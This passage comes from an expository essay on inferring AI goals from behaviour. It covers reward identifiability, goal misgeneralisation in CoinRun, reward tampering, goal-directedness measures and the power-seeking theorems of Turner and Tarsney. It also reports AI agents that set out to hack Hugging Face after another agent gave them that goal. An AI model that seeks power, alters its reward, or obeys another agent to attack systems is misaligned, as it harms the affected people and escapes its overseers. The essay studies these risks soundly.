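without changing which policies are optimal. Researchers call this potential shaping. When we add up the discounted rewards over a run, the Φ at the end of each step cancels the Φ at the start of the next. The total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. (If the run can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state.)

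Suppose a delivery robot goes from a depot to a street and then to a customer. It earns 10 for reaching the customer and nothing for the first step, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 on the street and 0 elsewhere. After shaping, the robot earns 4.5 for reaching the street and 5 for reaching the customer. Its discounted total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as the original 0.9 × 10. Returning to the depot earns it −5, so it can't gain by going back and forth. The new function leads to the same deliveries, even though it appears to reward being on the street for its own sake.

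*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, even when the data is unlimited. The comparisons in the table come from a person who makes Boltzmann-rational errors, which become rarer as the difference in total reward between the two options grows.

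| What the researcher observes | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Comparisons of complete runs | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach, and shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Every action probability of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Any shaping, and how an action's reward varies with where it leads, if the average stays the same |
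| All the optimal policies | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

The errors are useful because their frequency shows how much better one run is than another. With β = 1, the person picks the better of two runs 73% of the time if its total reward is 1 higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Someone who never made a mistake would pick the better run every time in either case, so their choices would show only which run is better. But this works only if people's errors follow this pattern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the match is rarely perfect.

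Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want a policy that is optimal in the same environment. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons of runs, because ranking them doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

The ambiguity causes bigger problems when the environment changes. Suppose a button takes a robot to room A or room B with equal probability, and the task then ends. The true reward is 4 for A and 6 for B, but the researcher's program has learned 10 for A and 0 for B. Both reward functions average 5, so watching an expert use the button can't reveal the error. If doing nothing earns 4.5, for example, pressing the button is better under both.

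Someone then repairs the button so that it leads to room B nine times in ten. Pressing it is now worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8 on the true reward function, but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on the learned one, where doing nothing scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a change alters the probabilities of an action's results, a reward function that fits such data perfectly could then give that action any average reward. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on where an action leads. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, the program couldn't have made this error.

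We could learn more about an agent's reward function by watching it in many settings where its actions have different effects. If it behaved optimally under every possible rule about what its actions lead to, its policies would determine its reward function, except for the zero point and the unit. This result doesn't apply directly to people, because they don't behave optimally.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

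A chess player who blunders may still want to win. To infer her goal from her moves, an observer has to know which ones were mistakes, but recognising a mistake requires knowing what she was trying to do.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If we assume nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever R is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that we know the whole policy.

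Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They show that three absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, paired with zero reward
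- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward function.

The second is close to the function Shah gave his twitching robot. Any pair that generates the person's behaviour gives a way to compute π, so π can't be much more complex than the simplest pair. Given π, each of the absurd pairs needs only a few more instructions, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair.

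Preferring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. Someone who always takes chocolate instead of liquorice may like chocolate and choose sensibly, or she may hate it and reliably choose whatever she likes least. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra instructions. If she likes chocolate, a machine that accepted the second explanation and chose on her behalf would give her liquorice.

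If we can't rule out any reward function, a machine acting on the person's behalf could do great harm. Whatever policy it follows, that policy will, under some reward function, fall short of the best policy by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

The argument that simplicity would choose the wrong pair also depends on the pair that people would find reasonable being more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a reasonable pair has to describe human biases in detail. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner has to include such differences. People also disagree about what counts as an error, for example over the Allais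 choices.

Critics have replied that a complex pair can still be the simplest way to generate complex behaviour. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by combining her real goals with her real mistakes, the absurd pairs will need slightly longer programs than the reasonable one. The critics add that the argument would also undermine physics. A law of nature that just lists everything that ever happens fits all the evidence, but nobody concludes that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

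The first reply exposes a gap in the argument, but a reversed pair that is only "slightly longer" may still be too probable to dismiss. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, a reversed pair two bits longer than the original has a quarter of its weight. If those were the only two candidates, an observer would assign a 20% chance that the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

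The comparison with physics is less helpful because we can predict a person's behaviour without separating her goals from her mistakes. Any combination of goals and mistakes that generates her behaviour predicts it equally well. We need the right combination only if we want to help her or predict what she would do if she reasoned better. The shortest program for her behaviour may not have a part that corresponds to her goals.

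Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or an approximately rational choice, and that these can't come from observation alone. Since people often agree about one another's goals, they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, we usually assume that a chess player who groans after losing her queen didn't mean to lose it.

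### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

If we already know an agent's goal, we can learn a lot about its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone interferes with their surroundings. A thermostat isn't such an agent, because if we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. An agent that coped with every change of this kind would have to behave as if it knew what caused what.

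Suppose an agent chooses between two drugs and cares only about curing the patient. Drug A always has a 50% chance of working. Drug B works only for patients with a certain gene, and we don't know how effective the agent thinks it is for them. We tell the agent the probability α that a patient has the gene, and watch what it chooses as α rises. If it switches from A to B at α = 0.625, it must be treating B as having a chance c of working for these patients such that

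0.625 × c = 0.5

and so c = 0.8.

Repeating this method across many kinds of interference yields an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The closer the agent's choices are to the best possible ones, the more accurate the model is. The theorem applies to single decisions in which the agent's choice doesn't alter its surroundings. In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. For goals of n sequential steps, the error in each probability they extract shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. According to Levine, it is still an open problem how many observations of an agent's actual choices the original method needs.

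Both results depend on knowing the goal. If the agent considers a cure by drug B only 80% as good, perhaps because of side effects, the same switch at 0.625 means 0.625 × 0.8 × c = 0.5, so c = 1. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from its choices whether the agent doubts the drug or dislikes the side effects.

### Two policies with the same training score

Developers often know much more about how they trained an AI system than about its goals. But training, like the searches for the warehouse robot's plan, can return any of several policies that score equally well.

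In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the program's skills carry over to the new situation but the goal it appears to pursue isn't the one its developers intended.

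A policy of going to the coin and a policy of going to the right-hand end get the same score on every training level, so the scores can't determine which one the program learned. That must depend on something else, such as which policy is easier for the network to represent or which training reaches first. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification after finding that models trained in the same way could do equally well on standard tests but behave differently in conditions closer to real use.

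More varied training can separate two programs that previously scored the same. Suppose one training level in 100 has the coin somewhere other than the end, and a program that always runs to the end misses it every time. That program now scores 99 for every 100 that a coin-seeking program scores. A thorough search would find the coin-seeking program, but a search that stops within 1% of the maximum could return either. Even a program that always finds the coin might be looking for anything round and yellow, since no level has yet tested for that. If a program runs past a coin, we still can't tell what its goal is, because it might be heading for the final wall or just moving right for as long as it can.

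### Why reward need not be the agent's goal

Levine warns that when developers train a system to maximise reward, reward is often not its utility function, and cites the CoinRun experiment and Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program waits until a run is over. For each action in the run, it then adjusts the system's parameters θ by

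Δθ = η × G × ∇ log π(a | h).

Here h is the history up to that action, a is the action the system took, and π(a | h) is the probability it gave to that action. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the system more likely to take a again after h. G is the total reward for the run, and η sets the size of the step.

During training, reward affects how far the parameters move, but the system need not observe or represent it. When training ends, the developers can delete the code that calculates the reward and the system will act as before. In the game CoinRun, each success made moving right more likely on levels where the coin was to the right. The update formula doesn't determine whether the network will respond to the coin or to the presence of more of the level on that side.

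Potential shaping gives another reason not to equate an agent's utility function with the reward function used to train it. Suppose one developer trains the delivery robot with the original reward function and another uses the shaped version, which also rewards reaching the street. If both training runs find an optimal policy and only one exists, the two robots behave identically. If each robot's utility function were the reward function its developer used, the robots would have different goals, but their behaviour in that environment would not reveal the difference.

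"Reward" can also refer to several things that normally go together, including the coin, the score it adds and the number stored in the computer's memory. A system that cared about any one of these would do equally well in training, as long as it couldn't change one without the others. If the system later gained access to the memory, it would have a reason to alter the stored number if it cared about that number, but not if it cared about coins.

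None of this rules out a trained system that has reward as its goal. A system that understood how its developers scored it and aimed for a high score would do very well in training, so training might produce one. The training results alone don't show how likely this is. Levine writes that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

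Some systems also take on goals after training. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. Such a system may pursue different goals after different messages, so we can't infer what it will pursue next from its record with earlier messages unless we know how it responds to new ones.

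## Which added assumptions make the model predict behaviour?

Any behaviour fits some utility function, and an agent's past choices rarely narrow the candidates to one. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires an added assumption about its utility function. One approach is to consider only simple utility functions. Another is to consider a wide range of them and work out which actions are best under most of them.

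### When a goal is shorter than the behaviour

Suppose a robot moves around a building with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits. Listing the exit it takes at every junction takes 2 bits per junction, or 2,000 bits in total. But if the robot always takes the shortest route to one junction, and we already have a map and a program that finds shortest routes, we only need to name that junction, which takes about 10 bits.

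The shorter description, the goal, also gives us more information. If somebody blocks a corridor, the list still predicts that the robot will enter it, but the goal predicts a detour.

Attributing a goal to a robot doesn't always shorten the description of its behaviour. A robot that always takes the exit on its left already has a very short description. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot contains a copy of the robot's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. Assuming that agents have simple goals also excludes some sensible people. "Never tell a lie" is a short rule about actions, but a utility function over end states would have to be long to produce the same behaviour, so we can predict an honest person better from the rule.

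The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "the intentional stance" for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict its path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heats the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as "tries to keep the room at the set temperature". For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "wants to win" is a much shorter description than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up the neural network that chooses its moves.

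### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. They call something a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal. Before seeing any behaviour, they treat the two as equally likely. After seeing some, they calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

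They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move by looking at its last move and the square in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The probabilities they report imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
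| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reflex was unlikely to lead there.

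The method's main weakness is that its answer depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, but favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one if the observer allowed the goal to change. The method also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the calculation left out the possibility that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

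Listing more devices doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we include every device that a computer program could describe and give shorter programs more weight. One of these programs can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But their method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for long goals. In close cases, whether something counts as an agent will depend on how we choose to weigh length and running time.

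### How much does a goal help us predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG(π) = max_β E[ Σ ( log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is the option it chooses at each decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average when the system follows π. The model policy π_β favours options with higher expected utility but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. For a single decision, π_β is the Boltzmann-rational model, with β as the agent's reliability. We use whichever β predicts best, so an unreliable agent can still count as having a goal.

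Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

using natural logarithms. A coin toss would score log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative.

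Multiplying the utility function by 10 doesn't change the score, since dividing β by 10 cancels the effect. The score is zero for any goal the system can't influence. If we don't know the goal, we can try every utility function in some class and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the goal region larger, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because many policies reach a large region and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it were pursuing a narrower goal.

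The measure depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, any policy that doesn't choose at random gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If we leave out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. They advise treating the score as evidence from one set of variables, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

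One of their theorems makes the choice of variables a little easier. Suppose a system can affect next week's state of the world only by changing tomorrow's. If we consider every possible utility function over each state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. We therefore don't have to watch for a week to find evidence of a goal that concerns next week.

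### Policies that suit many reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, imagine two ways of producing a policy. We could pick one at random, or we could pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is optimal for it. Their measure for a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

so a policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for more reward functions than an average policy is. To include simplicity, they also draw sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. A policy that does well on these usually has to plan further ahead.

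Calculating G directly is impractical, so they generate policies both ways and train a program to tell which way produced each one. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. Optimal policies were less likely to do this and tended to pass through states with more exits.

They also tried the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one random token. A classifier that learned to tell these copies apart by their internal activity could also tell apart copies trained on a different set of maths problems.

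There is no independent way to check that the classifiers detect goal-directedness. The language-model classifier might detect only a difference in how the copies were scored, since predicting one token of a solution doesn't obviously require more planning than predicting all of them. In the small worlds, where the definition applies more exactly, Xu and Rivera's classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish policies for sparse reward functions from policies for ordinary ones.

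### Left or right?

Xu and Rivera's measure counts how many goals favour a given policy. We can also use this kind of count to forecast an agent's behaviour when we don't know its goal.

Suppose an agent first goes left or right and then presses one of three buttons. If it went left, every button takes it to the same room. If it went right, each button takes it to a different room. There are four rooms in all, and we draw each room's utility independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the probability that the agent should go right is 3/4.

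Now suppose the agent cares about its whole history of actions. Three histories begin with left and three with right, because pressing the first button after going left gives a different history from pressing the second. If we give each history an independent random utility, the best history is equally likely to begin with left or right.

| What has a utility | Number on the left | Number on the right | Probability that right is best |
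|---|---|---|---|
| The room where the agent ends up | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of actions | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

The agent maximises expected utility in both cases, and we know equally little about what it likes. The prediction that it will probably go right comes entirely from assuming that it cares only about where it ends up.

If the agent cares only about the rooms, each of the three plans that go right is optimal with probability 1/4. The three plans that go left tie, so an agent that breaks ties at random picks each of them with probability 1/12. Picking one of the six plans at random would give each a probability of 1/6. By Xu and Rivera's measure, each plan that goes right therefore scores 1.5 and each plan that goes left scores 0.5.

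### Subgoals that many goals share

Omohundro's forecast about AI rests on a similar claim, that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal from changing and acquire resources. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has destroyed it, so either goal gives it a reason to protect itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the claim in 2012 and called such subgoals convergent, meaning that achieving them would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

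*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) observes that many of these subgoals are ways of gaining or keeping power. If agents with different final goals do converge on these subgoals, we can predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. This prediction matters for safety because an agent that seeks power over people might do great harm whatever it wants the power for.

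To predict how often agents will pursue a subgoal that is useful for many goals, we also need to know what the available actions lead to and how the possible goals are distributed.

### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, earns a reward in each and maximises its discounted total reward. They define the power of a state s as

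POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

where R is a reward function, γ is the discount factor, and V*_R(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s. E_R means the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for s itself, because the agent gets that whatever it does next.

Suppose the agent in the example stays forever in the room it reaches, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it goes left, it can reach only one room, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single room. If it goes right, it can pick the best of three rooms, so its power is 3/4, the average reward of the best of three.

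Their main result doesn't require us to know the distribution of rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the conditions. Suppose two actions lead to parts of the world that the agent won't otherwise reach, and the first part contains a copy of the second. Then for most reward functions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, whatever the discount factor.

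"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. If the four rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 rearrangements, and in 18 of them the 4 is on the right.

The proof pairs up reward functions. In the example, the room on the left is a copy of each room on the right. If a reward function makes the left-hand room the best, swapping that room's reward with that of the first room on the right gives a function that makes a room on the right the best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many functions favour right as left. Some functions, such as those that make the second room on the right the best, favour right both before and after the swap.

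The pairing argument guarantees only half of the rearrangements, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that more copies strengthen the tendency. In one small example, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to avoid a dead end. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over the states of the video game Pac-Man would make it best to die immediately.

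The theorem helps predict behaviour only when its conditions hold. If rewards attach to whole histories in the example, left and right contain copies of each other, so neither has the higher count. The theorem also requires the world to have the right structure. Xu and Rivera created small worlds, randomly setting where each action was likely to lead, then drew 10,000 random reward functions and found an optimal policy for each. No policy came up more than about three times, so they could predict almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it was optimal for some random reward function.

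The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. A developer who trains a robot to stay in the left-hand room isn't picking a rearrangement at random, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce each kind of goal. According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that such results don't strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe.

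### What counts as power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also challenged the claim in 2024. He accepts that some subgoals are convergent, but he doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. As Tarsney explains, Gallow mostly argues that the existing arguments fail to support the claim, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false.

One of his objections is that power is useful to everyone by definition if "power" means being able to pursue our own ends effectively without giving anything up. We can't use this definition to predict what an agent will do until we know its ends. For example, a thousand tonnes of steel gives power in this sense to someone who wants to build a bridge, but not to someone who wants a quiet afternoon.

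Tarsney tries to avoid this by defining power without reference to the agent's goals. The agent in his model faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Its power in any position is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

He then gives the agent a random utility function. The distribution can be anything that meets three conditions. It has to treat all outcomes alike, it can't rule out any range of utility functions, and it must give zero probability to being indifferent between all outcomes. If the agent has a choice between two positions, A and B, and breaks any ties at random, Tarsney proves the following:

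| How A compares with B | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More than half the time |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set | With probability 1 |
| After we swap some outcomes in B's lotteries, A offers all of them, and more | At least half the time |
| After such a swap, B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set | More than half the time |

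A lottery lies strictly inside A's set if every small enough change to its probabilities gives another lottery that A offers.

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others too. Free information has a similar effect, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources such as money may come close to the second row if they help with every possible goal.

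These results also imply that if B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, an agent that isn't indifferent between everything will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get A instead of B. Tarsney regards this as one reason the results are more than trivial, even though their proofs are fairly simple.

Real choices seldom fit the first two rows, since most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. A person who spends ten years becoming a government minister gives up ten years of doing other things. The last two rows cover more cases, but many pairs of positions don't fit any of the four rows.

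Tarsney proves that no definition of power can fill all the gaps. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
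| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it chooses A. The hard-to-please agent wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome, so it chooses B. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions in which nearly every agent is easy to please, and others in which nearly every agent is hard to please. If we know only that the conditions hold, we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose, so no ranking of A and B by power would help us predict the choice.

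The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser prefers any other position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence will be most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of getting such power. It may be of little use for predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is usually risky and uses a lot of resources.

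The left–right example shows how much costs can matter. Suppose each room's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and going right costs c. The probability that right is still the better choice is

(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

which is 0.75 if going right is free, 0.65 if it costs 0.1 and about 0.5 if it costs 0.25. At a cost of 0.3, the agent will probably go left. A different distribution would give different figures, and Tarsney leaves calculations of this kind to future work because nobody has a well-supported distribution for the goals of future AI systems.

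### Goals of limited scope

An agent can also maximise expected utility without caring about much of the world, in which case it may have little use for resources such as a power station. A chess program, however strong, considers only legal moves and never looks for a way to distract its opponent or take over another computer. A programming assistant might care only about the quality of the code it hands over today.

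Utility functions over actions, like the one Shah gave the twitching robot, can also describe useful systems. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit. A second program gets a utility of 1 if it copies the first program's trade when that trade is legal, or makes no trade when it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The second program maximises expected utility and makes nearly as much money as the first could make by trading legally, but it gets no utility from illegal trades, however profitable.

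More resources help even an agent with a narrow goal, but the benefit may be very small. Somebody who only wants to protect one house can always hire another guard. But if utility is 1 when the house is safe and 0 otherwise, and the house is already safe with probability 0.999, perfect protection would add only 0.001 to the owner's expected utility. Any plan to achieve it that reduced expected utility by more than that would be a mistake. An agent that wants as many houses as possible has no such limit, since twice the resources might buy twice as many houses.

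A small benefit can still matter, as it did when the warehouse robot skipped its precautions. An exact maximiser would take over the neighbourhood to make the house 0.0001 safer if it lost nothing it cares about by doing so. A limited goal is therefore safer if it also penalises such plans, or if the agent never considers them.

Tarsney accepts that agents may have preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. If this aversion can be strong enough, we can no longer be certain that an agent will choose the more powerful position, even in the second row of his table. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion to it. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel out, and agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not.

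Supporters of the convergence argument can still defend the assumption that agents care about outcomes by pointing to how developers produce AI systems. Results are often easier to grade than actions. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Customers also pay for results, and an agent that can find its own way to a result is more useful than one that needs instructions at every step. If training rewards results, the systems it produces will probably choose actions for their effects on the future, and so resemble the agent that cares about rooms more than the one that cares about sequences of buttons.

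This is a reason to expect agents to have goals about the future, but those goals need not be unlimited. Developers can grade actions as well as results, for example by having a supervisor approve each step, or by training one system to imitate another except where the other breaks a rule. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because customers don't want an assistant that empties the firm's bank account to finish a job. But these methods cost extra, and a company racing its competitors may decide not to pay for them. A supervisor may also struggle to judge the actions of a system that knows more than they do.

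Rewarding results also doesn't determine how far into the future a system's goals extend. Suppose training tasks last an hour and nothing a system does in them affects what happens later. A system with goals only for that hour and one with goals for the next ten years could then score the same, like the two CoinRun policies. If their actions did have later effects, only the second would have a reason to spend the hour gathering resources for the following day.

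## Do today's AI systems behave like expected utility maximisers?

A utility function predicts many of the choices that today's large language models make, but their choices are inconsistent often enough to fail strict tests of expected utility maximisation. Most of the evidence on their preferences comes from asking them to choose between short descriptions, and a model may choose differently when carrying out a task.

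### What a test has to fix in advance

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so to test whether a model maximises expected utility, a researcher has to decide what the outcomes are, which options the model has and when two choices count as the same. Suppose a model is asked to choose between a kayak and a pet parrot, and chooses whichever the question lists first. Its choices are consistent if the order is part of the outcome, because it takes the first option each time. Otherwise, it has contradicted itself or has no preference between the two.

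In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) would give a model the same choice in several wordings and count any inconsistency in its answers against it. But he would compare only answers the model gives in a single role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles.

### Bets, budgets and tickets

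Andrews proposes three tests that need only a finite number of answers from a model. The classical axioms cover every possible lottery, and a finite list of choices can't violate some of them, such as continuity. His tests instead use theorems about finite data. A model passes if and only if some credences, some utility function or some combination of the two would fit all its answers.

For credences, the test looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. At those odds, it should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. It would then spend 55 cents and get back 50 whatever the weather. Andrews measures the inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

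L = max_b min_j Σᵢ bᵢ × (1ᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and 1ᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in state j and 0 otherwise. bᵢ is the bettor's stake on event i, which is negative if the bettor sells the ticket to the model. In the example, the bettor's best stakes are −0.5 on each event, and L is 0.05. Bruno de Finetti proved that L is zero exactly when the answers fit some probability function.

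The test for preferences uses a model's spending choices. Suppose an apple costs $1 and a banana $2, and a model spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 bananas. The next day the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 bananas. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the model chose each basket over the other when it could have bought the other and kept $2. If it always prefers more fruit, no fixed utility function fits both choices.

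Afriat's condition, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out such circles of any length. An agent reveals a preference for basket x over basket y if it bought x when it could have afforded y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. The condition is that an agent that reveals this preference never buys y when x would have cost less than the agent spent. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices meet this condition if and only if they maximise some utility function on which more is always better.

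To measure how inconsistent a set of choices is, researchers count a basket as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The score is the largest e at which no violation of consistency remains. The fruit buyer scores 0.8, and a consistent buyer scores 1.

A model might have consistent credences and consistent tastes but fail to combine them, so Andrews also uses a condition for choices under uncertainty that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose one kind of ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and the model can buy fractions of a ticket.

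| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 6 | 4 | $5.00 |
| Round 2 | $0.30 | $0.60 | 5 | 8 | $6.30 |

These choices pass Afriat's test, because the second set of tickets would have cost $6.50 in the first round, more than the model spent. But they don't fit expected utility maximisation if each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. In the first round, the model bought tickets until another rain ticket was worth as much to it as another dry one. In the second round, it had fewer rain tickets and more dry ones, so another rain ticket should have been worth at least as much as another dry one. Rain tickets also cost half as much as dry ones, so the model should have bought more of them.

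Echenique and Saito's condition covers every comparison of this kind. An agent that avoids bets with unknown probabilities can fail the condition, though some people would want an AI system to be cautious in that way. Echenique and Saito also give a weaker version for agents like Ben, who valued a dollar more on rainy days.

Andrews proposes a method but reports no experiments of his own. He found no earlier study that ran a test like Echenique and Saito's on language models. On spending decisions, he cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. Its average scores were above 0.997, higher than people get in comparable experiments. He notes that tests with more goods and more budgets may be harder to pass.

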